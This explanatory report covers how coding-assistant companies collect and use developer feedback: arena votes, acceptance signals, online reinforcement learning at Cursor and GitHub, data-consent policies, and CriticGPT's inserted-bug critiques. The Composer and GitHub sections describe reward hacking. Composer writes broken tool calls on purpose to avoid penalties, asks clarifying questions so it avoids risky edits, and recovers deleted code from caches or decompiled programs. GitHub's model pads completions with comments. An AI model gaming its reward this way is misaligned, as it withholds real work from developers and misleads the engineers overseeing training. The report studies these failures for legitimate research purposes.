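The published totals amount to one vote for every 388 suggestions, or one for every 194 pairs if the total counts both suggestions in each pair. Arena had earlier reported over 10,000 comparisons from about 100,000 completions. The gap is so large that the two totals probably count different things, such as suggestions generated and suggestions displayed. By either count, most suggestions led to no vote.

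A low rate doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between two answers. Suppose that continuing to type has a score of its own, $r_0$, and that developers choose among three options instead of two:

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + e^{r_0}}$$

If A scores 1, B scores 0 and typing scores 4, developers accept A 4.7% of the time and B 1.7%, and ignore both in the remaining 94%. A still gets 73% of the acceptances, the same share it would get if developers had to choose one of the two. The option to keep typing doesn't change how acceptances split between A and B, at least if developers behave as the formula assumes.

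The mix of requests in the data does change, because a vote exists only where a developer wanted one of the suggestions. Routine lines that a model can easily guess will produce many votes, while the hard part of a function, where both models fail and the developer writes the code alone, will produce hardly any. NVIDIA's paid annotators judged whatever the project assigned them and could mark both answers invalid. Copilot Arena's votes cannot record that both answers were bad, and the rejected answer is often a weak negative example because the developer would have been happy with it.

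Developers also vote before they have used the code. Someone may press Tab on a version of the file-reading function that leaves the file open, notice the mistake a minute later and rewrite it, but that version remains the chosen answer in the data. Chi and colleagues' list of future work includes measuring how long accepted code survives.

### Private code

To produce a completion, the extension sends the open file to the project's servers and on to the companies that run the models. Users can't switch this off. By default, the project also keeps the code for research. A "Debug" setting lets the project log code only for debugging, and a "Private" setting stops the logging. Users who may want their data deleted later have to create an account first.

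These settings matter more for training than for ranking, because a preference pair must include the request and both answers, while a leaderboard needs only the names of the two models and the winner. The instructions also advise people with sensitive code to opt out, so the remaining code probably contains more hobby projects and coursework, and less commercial software, than developers write overall. The team has been cautious about releasing the rest, and *BigCodeArena* lists only 114 publicly available examples from Copilot Arena.

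### Comparing edits and whole tasks

Copilot Arena also has an edit mode. The developer highlights some code, types an instruction, and sees two proposed edits side by side as *diffs*, which mark the lines that each edit would add and remove. The instructions are short, with a median of 34 characters in Arena's analysis of over 3,000 votes on six models.

*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on this kind of data. Its extension has nearly the same instructions and privacy settings as Copilot Arena, and most of the votes may well be the same. Developers accepted one of the two edits 85.4% of the time, presumably because they had asked for them. They chose the left edit 50.8% of the time and the right edit 34.6%, so 60% of the accepted edits were on the left. This is a much weaker position effect than the 86% for stacked completions.

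No experiment has isolated the cause of the smaller position effect, since the layout, the task and the controls all differ. But a developer who has stopped to write an instruction is already prepared to read the answer. Requested edits therefore look like the better source of labels if the aim is to collect informative labels rather than many.

Even the effect of length seems to differ between completions and edits. Longer completions tended to win, while Arena found that people tended to prefer shorter edits, though it notes that this may be because the better models wrote less. A reward model trained on completions could therefore learn a length preference that is wrong for edits.

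The developers' instructions are very different from what a paid annotator would write. One developer asked for "python style" instead of "R style", others pasted in an error message without comment, and one wrote only "remove" with nothing highlighted. The code surrounding that last request contained faulty functions for removing parts of a graph, and the developer apparently wanted working versions.

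Chi and colleagues turned this material into a benchmark that uses tests instead of votes. They selected about 470 Python and JavaScript edits from 2,672 accepted ones, and five programmers managed to write tests for 109 of them. Translation into other human languages brought the total to 540 problems. The team dropped trivial and stylistic requests, such as adding a comment. That makes sense for a benchmark, but it removes the cases where a developer's preference would add most to what tests can measure.

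Windsurf, a commercial code editor, has extended paired comparison to agents that carry out whole tasks. Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) describes two agents with hidden names working side by side on the developer's own project. According to Cognition's *Arena Mode*, each agent has a separate copy of the files, and clicking "X is better" discards the other agent's conversation and continues from the winner's work. The developer therefore has a practical reason to choose carefully.

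Cognition, the company behind Windsurf, lets speed influence developers' votes, unlike Copilot Arena. A developer can vote for the first agent to finish, if its work is good enough, without waiting for the other. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* drew on 40,000 votes from one week. Gemini 3 Pro did better on its low reasoning setting than on its high one, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, beat GPT-5.2. Cognition's own fast model also did well, so the company had an interest in counting speed.

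Counting speed is reasonable when choosing a product but causes trouble in training. A reward model whose only input is the two answers has no information that one arrived a minute earlier, so it will learn to link the vote to something in the code. The developer may not even have read the rejected answer. Cognition stopped maintaining the leaderboard, and its final results date from 30 June 2026.

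### Running both programs before voting

In all these interfaces, developers can vote without running either version. *BigCodeArena* lets people run the code first, but on a website rather than in their own editor and project. A visitor types a request, and two models each write a program. The site runs both in *sandboxes*, isolated environments where a faulty program can do no damage, and shows the results only when both have finished. The visitor can click around, try inputs, and edit the code. They can vote for A, B, tie or both bad, and can also vote separately on qualities such as correctness and maintainability.

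Over five months in 2025, the project collected 14,123 conversations. Its main analysis used 4,731 votes, all from conversations in which the code ran and the visitor made at least two requests.

The project's main example is a request for a photo gallery that adapts to the size of the screen. The two programs written in response both look sensible as source code, but only one displays a proper grid of pictures when run. Running the code exposes crashes, blank pages, buttons that do nothing and broken layouts. It is especially useful for games, which can build without errors and still freeze between scenes or show a character walking on the spot.

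Visitors can miss other faults even when they run the code. For example, someone who runs the file-reading function on an ordinary file won't learn whether it closes the file afterwards or would open files outside the permitted folder. The site also tells its models to put the whole program in a single file, so the votes don't measure how well a model organises a large project.

People also test only briefly. Of 5,557 recorded sessions, 72.0% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Their criteria can change as they test. One visitor who asked for an event planner first entered a date, a time and a dummy name to check that the form worked, then called the design boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. The visitor would have voted mainly on function after the first request and mainly on looks after the second.

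Most of the model judges that the project tested agreed with the votes more often when they were also given the results of running the code. This is expected, since the voters had seen those results too. It shows that running the code affects votes, but not that it makes them a more accurate measure of the code's quality.

### The filters behind Arena Webdev Preferences

In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) assembled a newer dataset, Arena Webdev Preferences, from 6,858 comparisons made in July 2026, and released 6,390 of them. The comparisons come from Code Arena, a website where a user asks for a web application, two anonymous agents each build it, and the user tries both versions and votes. The median application has 14 files and 1,540 lines of code, and the median user voted after 188 seconds. Hardly anyone can have read the code in that time, so the votes reflect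 how the applications look and behave.

The team filtered the comparisons in several ways:

- It dropped ties. Every remaining label names a winner, but the data no longer shows which differences users don't care about.
- It kept only applications in React, a popular JavaScript framework. Preferences about sites built in other ways are missing.
- Both applications had to build successfully. This removes the easy cases in which one agent produced nothing usable, and with them the clearest negative examples.
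- The two versions had to differ by at least 5% of their characters. That excludes near-copies, where a vote may be close to random, but also pairs that differ by a single small fault, which are the most precise training examples.
- Users had to spend between 60 seconds and 10 minutes on the applications. The minimum removes careless votes, along with quick and correct verdicts on an obviously broken page. The maximum probably removes people who left the page open and went away, and perhaps a few unusually thorough testers.
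- Votes from the European Union, the United Kingdom, four other European countries and unknown locations are absent.

Arena's 60-second minimum is strict compared with BigCodeArena, where most recorded sessions lasted less than 30 seconds. However, BigCodeArena timed people's use of the running program, while Arena counted the time from the agent's last message to the vote.

Together, the filters produce a clean set of comparisons between closely matched, working applications. The set is suitable for testing whether a judge can predict human votes, but it has a serious gap as training data, because a model in training will produce many applications that don't work.

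### From leaderboards to training

These platforms exist mainly to rank models. A ranking averages thousands of votes into one score per model, so a single arbitrary vote matters little. Arbitrary votes are a bigger problem in training, where a model has to learn from the content of each pair which features of the code led the developer to choose one suggestion over the other. The suggestions also come from whichever models were popular at the time, so they are not on-policy data for anyone training a different model.

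The published projects used the data they collected for evaluation. Copilot Arena's and Windsurf's votes each produced a leaderboard. The edits behind EDIT-Bench became test problems, and BigCodeArena's votes became a benchmark for reward models. In principle, any company that runs such a comparison could also train on the results, but none of these projects reports doing so.

The exception is Arena's web data. Chi, Hsu and colleagues trained a reward model on 20,160 private comparisons, collected earlier than the 6,858 but with the same structure. One version took the applications' code as input, and another took only recordings of a program using each application. They then used each version as the reward to train Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, to build web applications. To save money, the recordings at this stage came from a script that clicked buttons and filled in fields at random.

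Neither reward model had been trained on applications that didn't build, so the team had to set penalties by hand: −5 if the model submitted no build, −4.5 if the build failed, −4 if the environment crashed and −3.5 if the page didn't render. The reward came from human votes only when the application worked.

With these penalties in place for both versions, the model trained on recordings failed to build 11.5% of its applications, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on the code-reading reward. It also wrote 35.7% less code. Among applications that worked, its win rate against the original Qwen model rose by 6.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that votes from such a platform can improve a model, but each reward was used in only one training run, and a model that Arena had calibrated to its own data judged the final applications.

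## Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Copilot Arena took three months to collect 11,604 votes. Most coding assistants show one suggestion at a time and don't ask for a vote, but developers still react by pressing Tab to accept it, typing on, or deleting the code minutes later. An editor can log these reactions with almost no effort. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's completion model, also called Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and has just renamed the editor Grok Build, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, but the research on its models appeared under the old name.

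### What a reaction can mean

The simplest way to turn these reactions into labels is to count a suggestion as positive if the developer accepts it and negative if the developer ignores it or dismisses it with the Escape key. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) use this method at JetBrains in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*. Both labels are only loosely related to code quality.

Developers often accept a snippet and put off checking it, according to earlier studies cited by de Moor and colleagues. Someone might press Tab on the three-line file reader while planning to add the `with` block, because fixing the code is quicker than typing it. Some beginners follow suggestions that don't quite match what they want and then debug repeatedly without making progress, and the log of such a session may well contain many acceptances.

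Ignored suggestions are even harder to interpret. Only 31% of the completions that JetBrains' models generate reach the screen, partly because the developer has typed something else in the meantime, and developers accept 31% of those shown. Developers therefore accept about one in ten generated completions, and many of the others go unaccepted because of timing. A developer who is typing fast may also write `return text` by hand just after the editor suggests it, and a simple log would record that as a rejection even though the suggestion was exactly right.

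JetBrains counts a rejection separately, as a cancellation, when the developer presses Escape, clicks elsewhere or moves the cursor away. A cancellation is more likely than continued typing to indicate annoyance, though a developer may also move the cursor just to look at another line. When the team inspected suggestions whose acceptance or rejection its models had predicted wrongly, it found that the outcome often depended on personal preference.

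Edits made after an acceptance are more informative. If a developer accepts the three-line file reader and then adds the `with` block, the two versions make a close preference pair. But if the developer rewrites the function to read from a network address because the plan has changed, the same procedure marks good code as rejected. Code deleted a week later may have been faulty, or the whole feature may have been dropped. Faulty code may also survive, and be counted as good, because nobody reads it again.

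A developer using an agent, which works through a whole request in conversation, may also complain. "You changed the wrong file" is almost explicit feedback. The Qwen Team found that satisfied developers rarely offer praise. The usual sign of success is therefore the absence of a complaint. But a developer who gives up and does the work by hand doesn't complain either, and some complaints correct the developer's own unclear request rather than a mistake by the agent.

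### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's engineers wanted Tab to make fewer unwanted suggestions, so they had to decide how bad an unwanted suggestion is. In the simplified version of the reward that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a developer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

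$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of $0.75 \times 0.4 - 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$, so showing it is better than showing nothing. With a 10% chance, the expected reward is $0.075 - 0.225 = -0.15$, so showing nothing is better. At exactly 25%, the two options are equal because three rejections cancel out one acceptance.

Any other threshold $t$ works the same way, with rewards of $1-t$ and $-t$. Choosing $t$ means judging how disruptive an interruption is, and developers disagree about that. Some users of a similar feature in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, told GitHub that it suggested edits too eagerly, while others wanted suggestions immediately and continuously. A reward with one threshold for everyone averages these preferences.

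The actual reward for Tab also accounts for a suggestion's size and the option to jump to another place in the code. With a flat reward, a closing bracket that developers accept 95% of the time would earn 0.70, while a complete, useful function with a 45% chance of acceptance would earn only 0.20. GitHub ran into this problem with the original Copilot, which it had optimised for acceptance rate. GitHub writes in *The road to better completions* that this focus could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters the developer keeps.

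Measures that favour longer code can also encourage padding. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning pushed the model towards longer completions, and the model padded them with comments. GitHub's engineers then penalised unnecessary comments.

### The policy gradient

Other companies had already trained a separate model to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion, and hid suggestions with a low score. Jackson and colleagues cite an outside analysis of Copilot from 2022, which found that it used a small model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted to change the model that wrote the suggestions rather than only hide bad ones, so it used a *policy gradient* method, which adjusts a model directly towards actions that earned a high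 reward.

The *policy* is the model's rule for choosing what to do, here written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$: the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ when the code is in state $s$. An action is either a particular suggestion or silence. If $J$ is the average reward and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for one action, the policy gradient theorem states that

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

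The left side is the direction of parameter change that raises the average reward fastest. On the right, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction that makes one action more likely, and the reward determines how far to go in that direction, or whether to go the opposite way.

Suppose Tab shows the same suggestion in the same situation 100 times and developers accept it 40 times. The acceptances push the probability of showing it up by $40 \times 0.75 = 30$ units and the rejections push it down by $60 \times 0.25 = 15$, for a net push of 15 upwards. With 10 acceptances, the pushes are 7.5 up and 22.5 down, for a net push of 15 downwards. When the probability of that suggestion falls, the probability of something else must rise, which may be showing no suggestion at all. The training program only adds up the pushes from what developers did, so it never has to estimate the acceptance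 probability $p$.

The formula holds only if the actions come from the model being updated, so Cursor needs on-policy data. Suppose an update makes Tab write `f.read()` where it used to write `f.readlines()`. The log from before the update contains many reactions to `f.readlines()` but very few to `f.read()`. Engineers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to actions that the new model takes more often than the old one did, but they can't recover reactions to suggestions that developers never saw.

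Cursor therefore releases a new version to its users, collects their reactions, updates the model and releases it again. Each round of release and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This is too short for Cursor to see whether the code is still there a week later, so it has to rely on early reactions, which are a weaker indicator of quality than survival.

When Tab shows no suggestion, developers have nothing to accept or reject, so there is no direct evidence if the model withholds suggestions too often in some situations. Policy gradient methods address this by keeping some randomness in the model's choices, so that it occasionally makes a suggestion it would normally withhold.

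### Fewer suggestions and a higher acceptance rate

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$). If developers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30, and ignore 49 instead of 70. That helps developers concentrate, but it doesn't show that the model writes better code.

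The same calculation works for GitHub's figures on three releases of Copilot's *next edit suggestions*, which propose changes to existing code. The last column below is based on the assumption that the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same across releases.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
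| Copilot next edits, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edits, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edits, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release seems to have increased the number of suggestions developers wanted. In the other releases, the acceptance rate rose while the number of suggestions fell. The rate at which developers hid suggestions also fell in every Copilot release, by 17.5% to 25.6%, so the versions that made fewer suggestions were probably less irritating. But a higher acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a model writes better code or has become better at choosing when not to make a suggestion.

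For these releases, GitHub first tried training a model on pull requests, because they show how developers changed code. The model performed worse than an ordinary language model. It tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing. A pull request shows only the final change, without the order of the steps or the attempts that the developer abandoned, and it contains almost no cases where the right action is to leave the code alone. GitHub then recorded the editing sessions of volunteers inside the company, and training on a small, carefully selected set of these sessions worked better than training on a larger set.

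For the later reinforcement learning, GitHub took the reward from a model that judged outputs against written criteria, not from developers' reactions. It used developers' behaviour only at the end, to compare finished models in live tests. Over one summer it tried almost thirty candidates, and none was good enough to replace the model in use. Using implicit feedback this way is more cautious than rewarding acceptance at every training step, which gives the model many more chances to learn behaviour that raises acceptance without helping anyone.

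### Feedback on whole tasks

Cursor later applied its method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. An agent reads files, runs commands and edits several parts of a project before it reports back, so the developer judges much more than an inline suggestion. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that can produce a new version of Composer about every five hours.

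Labs usually train agents in simulated projects, where they can reproduce the computing environment fairly exactly but have to guess how users will behave. Cursor's live system records how users respond to the current model and converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. After updating the model, Cursor runs it on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, to check for unexpected regressions. If it passes, users get the new version the same day. Even with on-policy data, which comes from the same model that is being updated, the signal is noisy, and each update needs a large batch.

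In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the project rose by 2.28%, and the share of users who sent a dissatisfied follow-up fell by 3.13%. The changes are small, which is believable for a model already in use, but Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and do not say how long an edit has to stay in place to count. Waiting times also fell by 10.3%, and faster answers alone might make some users less dissatisfied. Composer also found ways to attempt less, which could improve both figures because users can more easily keep cautious edits than ambitious ones.

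#### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing *tool calls*, instructions that the editor carries out. Cursor's training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer began to write broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward.

Discarding an example has much the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose success gets a reward of 1 and failure gets −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a serious attempt gets $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, which is worse than the zero that a discarded broken call effectively gets. Training makes serious attempts less likely but doesn't penalize broken calls, so the share of broken calls grows. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

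#### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It started asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written.

This was harder to fix because clarifying questions are often useful. If a developer asks for a function that reads a file safely, a good agent might well ask what should happen when the file is missing. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward made asking safer than editing however often Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall while monitoring the model and changed the reward so that the rate of editing stabilised. They have not published the new formula.

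Tab's reward deliberately has the same structure, with showing no suggestion as a safe choice that earns 0. This is sensible for completions that nobody requested, but a developer who has asked an agent for a change usually wants it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. They write that real users are "less forgiving" and that each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This is partly right, since a fall in the number of edits is easy to spot in a product that people use all day. But the argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. In both cases it didn't, so engineers had to change it.

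Users can also react only to what they notice, and feedback on Composer's edits typically arrives within an hour. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because developers will then judge a finished result. That feedback would still reflect only the faults visible when the developer judges the result.

#### Later versions

Longer tasks also make it harder to work out which step caused a failure. An attempt may include hundreds of tool calls, and a single reward at the end provides very little information about any one of them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method for correcting single mistakes. For example, if Composer tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training system returns to that step and adds a short hint listing the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one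 a higher probability. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards these new ones, for that step only. Cursor also used this method for coding style and communication.

Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, many of which used tests as the reward. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working project and the model has to write it again. The model found shortcuts here too, once recovering the outline of a deleted function from a leftover cache file and once decompiling a Java program to reconstruct part of a library. Cursor's increased use of synthetic tasks suggests that it regards live feedback as one of several sources of training signal.

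Cursor has since used its logs on a much larger scale. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI unit, and it says the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data about how people work with code and software tools. Such data can teach a model what developers and agents typically do, as well as which results developers liked.

### What JetBrains learned from users and what it didn't

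Pavlichenko and colleagues built the preference pairs for JetBrains' completion model, Mellum, without using accepted or rejected suggestions, although their abstract refers to preference training with "feedback from real-world scenarios". After ordinary fine-tuning, they had the model complete the same piece of code several times at different *temperatures* (a setting that controls how random the output is). A model judge scored the completions, and they used the scores to label them as good or bad. They also used a parser to cut long completions into shorter pieces in a style they preferred. They mention user data only as a future addition to the DPO stage.

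DPO mostly changed where Mellum ends its completions and what it leaves out of them. Their average length moved closer to that of the code programmers had written, and they contained fewer "TODO" comments and empty statements. Exact matches with the original code rose on JetBrains' benchmark but fell from 28.5% to 24.4% on RepoBench, a public test of predicting the next line. On SAFIM, a public test of filling gaps in code, the pass rate fell from 52.9% to 52.2%.

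JetBrains points out that RepoBench doesn't measure whether a model stops in the right place and is designed for models that can read more surrounding code than Mellum can. These limits may explain why Mellum scores low on RepoBench in general, but not why its score dropped after DPO, since they applied before DPO too. The drop is more likely due to the judge's preference for compact completions, which doesn't suit every test.

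The team also had people rate how useful completions were and compared several automatic measures with their ratings. For completions of several lines, a model judge agreed with the human ratings at a kappa of 0.50. A simple formula that counts how many lines match the original before the first mismatch agreed more closely, at 0.61. This judge may not have been the one that labelled the pairs, but the result suggests that users' reactions could have added useful information. JetBrains' live figures don't show how much DPO helped, because they compare Mellum with a much smaller model that runs on the developer's own computer, rather than with Mellum before DPO.

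JetBrains does use reactions to train the programs that surround Mellum. De Moor and colleagues built two small models that control when a suggestion appears. The *trigger* decides whether to request a completion, based on 120 pieces of information such as how fast the developer is typing. The *filter* also uses the finished completion to decide whether to show it. Both learned from accepted and rejected suggestions. The trigger's training data had roughly nine to twelve negative labels for every positive one, and the filter's had between two and three.

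In live tests, the filter raised the acceptance rate by 46.5% in Java, 32.9% in Python and 47.6% in Kotlin. The share of all code that developers wrote using code completion fell by about 10% to 14%. With at most 151 people in each group, that fall wasn't statistically significant, but it appeared in all three languages. Some fixed rules, such as hiding code that doesn't compile, probably contributed to the higher acceptance rates.

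A larger test of the trigger, with about 3,500 Kotlin users, all of whom also had the filter, showed a smaller version of the same trade-off. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7%, cancellations fell by 4.5%, and the share of code written with completion fell by 2.4%. The trigger blocked about 20% of requests, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8% because developers had changed how they worked, which created new occasions for a suggestion. No one could have predicted this from past logs, because each suggestion affects what the developer types next.

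The filter also limits its own training data. It hides the suggestions it predicts developers will reject, so JetBrains never learns whether they would have accepted them. To collect unbiased labels, the company has to switch the filter off, which makes the product noticeably worse for the users involved. The training set is therefore small. Cursor's approach of training the completion model directly might make a separate trigger unnecessary, as de Moor and colleagues acknowledge.

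They are more doubtful about acceptance as a goal because it tracks how productive developers feel. They cite a study from early 2025 in which experienced developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Assistants have improved a great deal since then, but a reward based on acceptance still can't detect this kind of error, because the mistaken developer supplies the label.

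### Whose reactions companies may use

These methods need a steady supply of other people's work. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used the interactions of people on its individual Copilot plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) to train its models unless they opt out. The data can include:

- requests to Copilot and the code around the cursor
- suggestions that the developer accepted or changed
- comments and documentation that the developer writes
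- file names, the structure of the project and how the developer moves through it
- ratings with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

GitHub had already trained on Microsoft employees' interactions and says that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages, but it gives no figures.

The policy excludes customers on the Business and Enterprise plans, all repositories owned by enterprises, and anyone who opts out. Users who previously refused to let GitHub collect data for product improvement remain opted out. Students and teachers who get the Pro plan for free are also exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

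GitHub also says that it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the copies stored on its servers. But when a developer uses Copilot in a private repository, Copilot has to process some of the code, and that code counts as interaction data. A freelancer who keeps a client's project in a private repository and never changes the default setting may therefore contribute parts of it to the training data.

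Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), users who don't opt out give GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to use their inputs and outputs to develop AI models. Opting out stops the collection from then on. For users in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent, although users can object. GitHub promises not to give the data to outside model providers for their own training.

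Excluding business accounts helps protect confidentiality, but it probably skews the sample. Developers on business plans are more likely to work in large, old projects with internal libraries, strict reviews and rules about which packages they may use. At a bank, for example, the right way to read a file might be to call an internal function that also records who opened it. A developer there would reject the `with` block, and GitHub wouldn't learn of it. Individual accounts include many professionals, but also many people writing small programs for themselves, who can accept anything that seems to work.

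Data from Microsoft's employees, and now from GitHub's own, fills part of this gap. These employees work on large professional projects, but they follow the conventions of one corporate group. Opting out probably skews the sample further, as it does in Copilot Arena. GitHub hasn't published figures on any of this. The skew probably matters more for learning which libraries and style developers prefer than for learning when to interrupt, which depends on things like typing speed.

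Cursor has a similar problem. Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, as it stood in June 2026, before the takeover, Cursor does not train on data from users who turn on "Privacy Mode". With the mode off, it may store prompts, code and editing actions and use them for training. Cursor has said it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose habits differ from the average. Those organisations would have to share the kind of data that privacy settings exist to protect.

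A change of owner can also widen the use of data that a company already collects. xAI says that "anonymized Cursor workflow data" went into the further training of Grok 4.6. Most users of Cursor's editor had signed up when the company was independent. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX introduced a new personal agent in August.

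Under the March 2026 terms of Zed, another code editor, users who rate a response give Zed permission to store that conversation and learn from it. Zed doesn't store conversations without a rating. This is the clearest form of consent among the three companies, and it produces explicit feedback. But the sample will be small and limited to conversations that users felt strongly enough about to rate. It will leave out uneventful sessions in which a developer takes a suggestion and carries on working.

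## Written error reports and deliberately inserted bugs

A thumbs-down or a deleted suggestion shows that a developer was unhappy with some code, but not why. An error annotation also records the fault's location, type, severity and effect, and may include a fix. The written explanation of the fault is called a *critique*.

### What an annotation contains

A developer who asks for a function that reads a file "safely" may want it to refuse any path outside one folder. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, show ChatGPT's answer to a request of this kind, where the permitted folder is `/safedir`. Cut down to its essentials, the answer works like this:

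```python
1  def open_safe(path):
2      full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
3      if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
4          raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
5      return open(full_path)
```

A reviewer might annotate it as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Lines 2 and 3 |
| Kind | Security: the check lets other folders through |
| Severity | High |
| Explanation | `/safedir_old/keys.txt` also starts with `/safedir`, so the function opens it. It also follows a link inside `/safedir` that points somewhere else. |
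| Fix | Use `os.path.realpath` on line 2 to resolve links. On line 3, check that `os.path.commonpath([full_path, "/safedir"])` equals `/safedir`. |

McAleese and colleagues' critic model found both problems in ChatGPT's original answer, but the only specific fix it suggested was `commonpath`. That would keep out `/safedir_old` but still follow the symbolic link, because `abspath` doesn't resolve links. A critique can explain a bug correctly and still suggest an incomplete fix, so a project should check the explanation and the fix separately.

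OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* sets out a similar format for model-written reviews. Each finding has a title of up to 80 characters, an explanation, a file and line range, a priority from 0 to 3 and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The review ends with a verdict on the whole change. The format has no field for the kind of fault or for a fix. Confidence scores from human annotators would also be useful, since whoever trains the model could give doubtful reports less weight.

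The annotation of `open_safe` can produce several training examples:

- a preference pair, with the repaired function as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one, differing in only two lines
- a repair example, with the request, the faulty code and the explanation as input and the fix as output
- a critique example, with the request and the code as input and the explanation as output
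- a test that tries to open `/safedir_old/keys.txt` and expects an error, which gives a verifiable reward for any future answer.

Training can also limit the loss to the faulty lines. A plain vote against the function provides none of this.

### Contractors who break working code

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, starting from a GPT-4 model, to write such critiques and help the people who label OpenAI's training data. It used the usual RLHF method, with critiques in place of answers.

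Comparing critiques is difficult, though. A contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim about a library, or may miss a serious fault that the critique also missed. Many answers have no serious fault at all. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to create faults, in a process it calls *tampering*:

1. The contractor edits code that ChatGPT wrote, inserting one or more subtle bugs.
2. The contractor describes each bug as if they had caught it in code review.
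3. The contractor runs a model critic on the altered code and checks that it misses each bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. The contractor rates four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions.

For example, a contractor could change `realpath` back to `abspath` in the repaired version of `open_safe`. The function would still open ordinary files and refuse `/safedir_old`, and only a symbolic link would expose the bug.

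OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the rule that the critic must miss the bug, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler. It also updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors wrote many of the later bugs to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

The rating form used a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "I'm unsure". It asked whether the critique

- pointed out the known bug
- missed any clear and severe problem
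- contained a nitpick
- contained an invented problem
- was concise.

Finally, contractors rated how good the critique was compared with the other three, and they had to explain their ratings. A more experienced reviewer checked a random sample of each contractor's tasks, with a median of 14% per contractor. Contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful than their own.

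### Why a known bug helps

Suppose two contractors compare critiques of `open_safe` without a description of the bug. One notices the problem with links and prefers the critique that mentions it. The other misses it and prefers a critique about the missing comments. If they had the description, both could check which critique mentions the bug.

McAleese and colleagues found this pattern. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique included the known bug than on any other question. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better for ordinary low-rated code from ChatGPT's training data, but agreed much more for code with an inserted bug. Inserted bugs are also more severe on average, so the description may not account for all of the increase in agreement.

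Critics trained only on unmodified code performed far worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs, as rated by GPT-4 in place of the human raters. The team suspects that disagreement among contractors produced a poorer reward model. Unmodified code also contains fewer serious faults to learn from.

A critic trained on inserted bugs learns to look for the bugs that contractors think of. CriticGPT, for example, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. OpenAI suggests training models to insert the bugs, which might make the bugs more like the mistakes an assistant really makes.

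Tampering also yields a preference pair for training an assistant, with the original code as the chosen answer and the nearly identical altered code as the rejected one. OpenAI trained classifiers on good and bad versions of code to detect tampering, and small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces. OpenAI doesn't report training an assistant on such pairs. They would be less useful than pairs based on the assistant's own errors, because they penalise mistakes that it might never have made.

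### How well CriticGPT did

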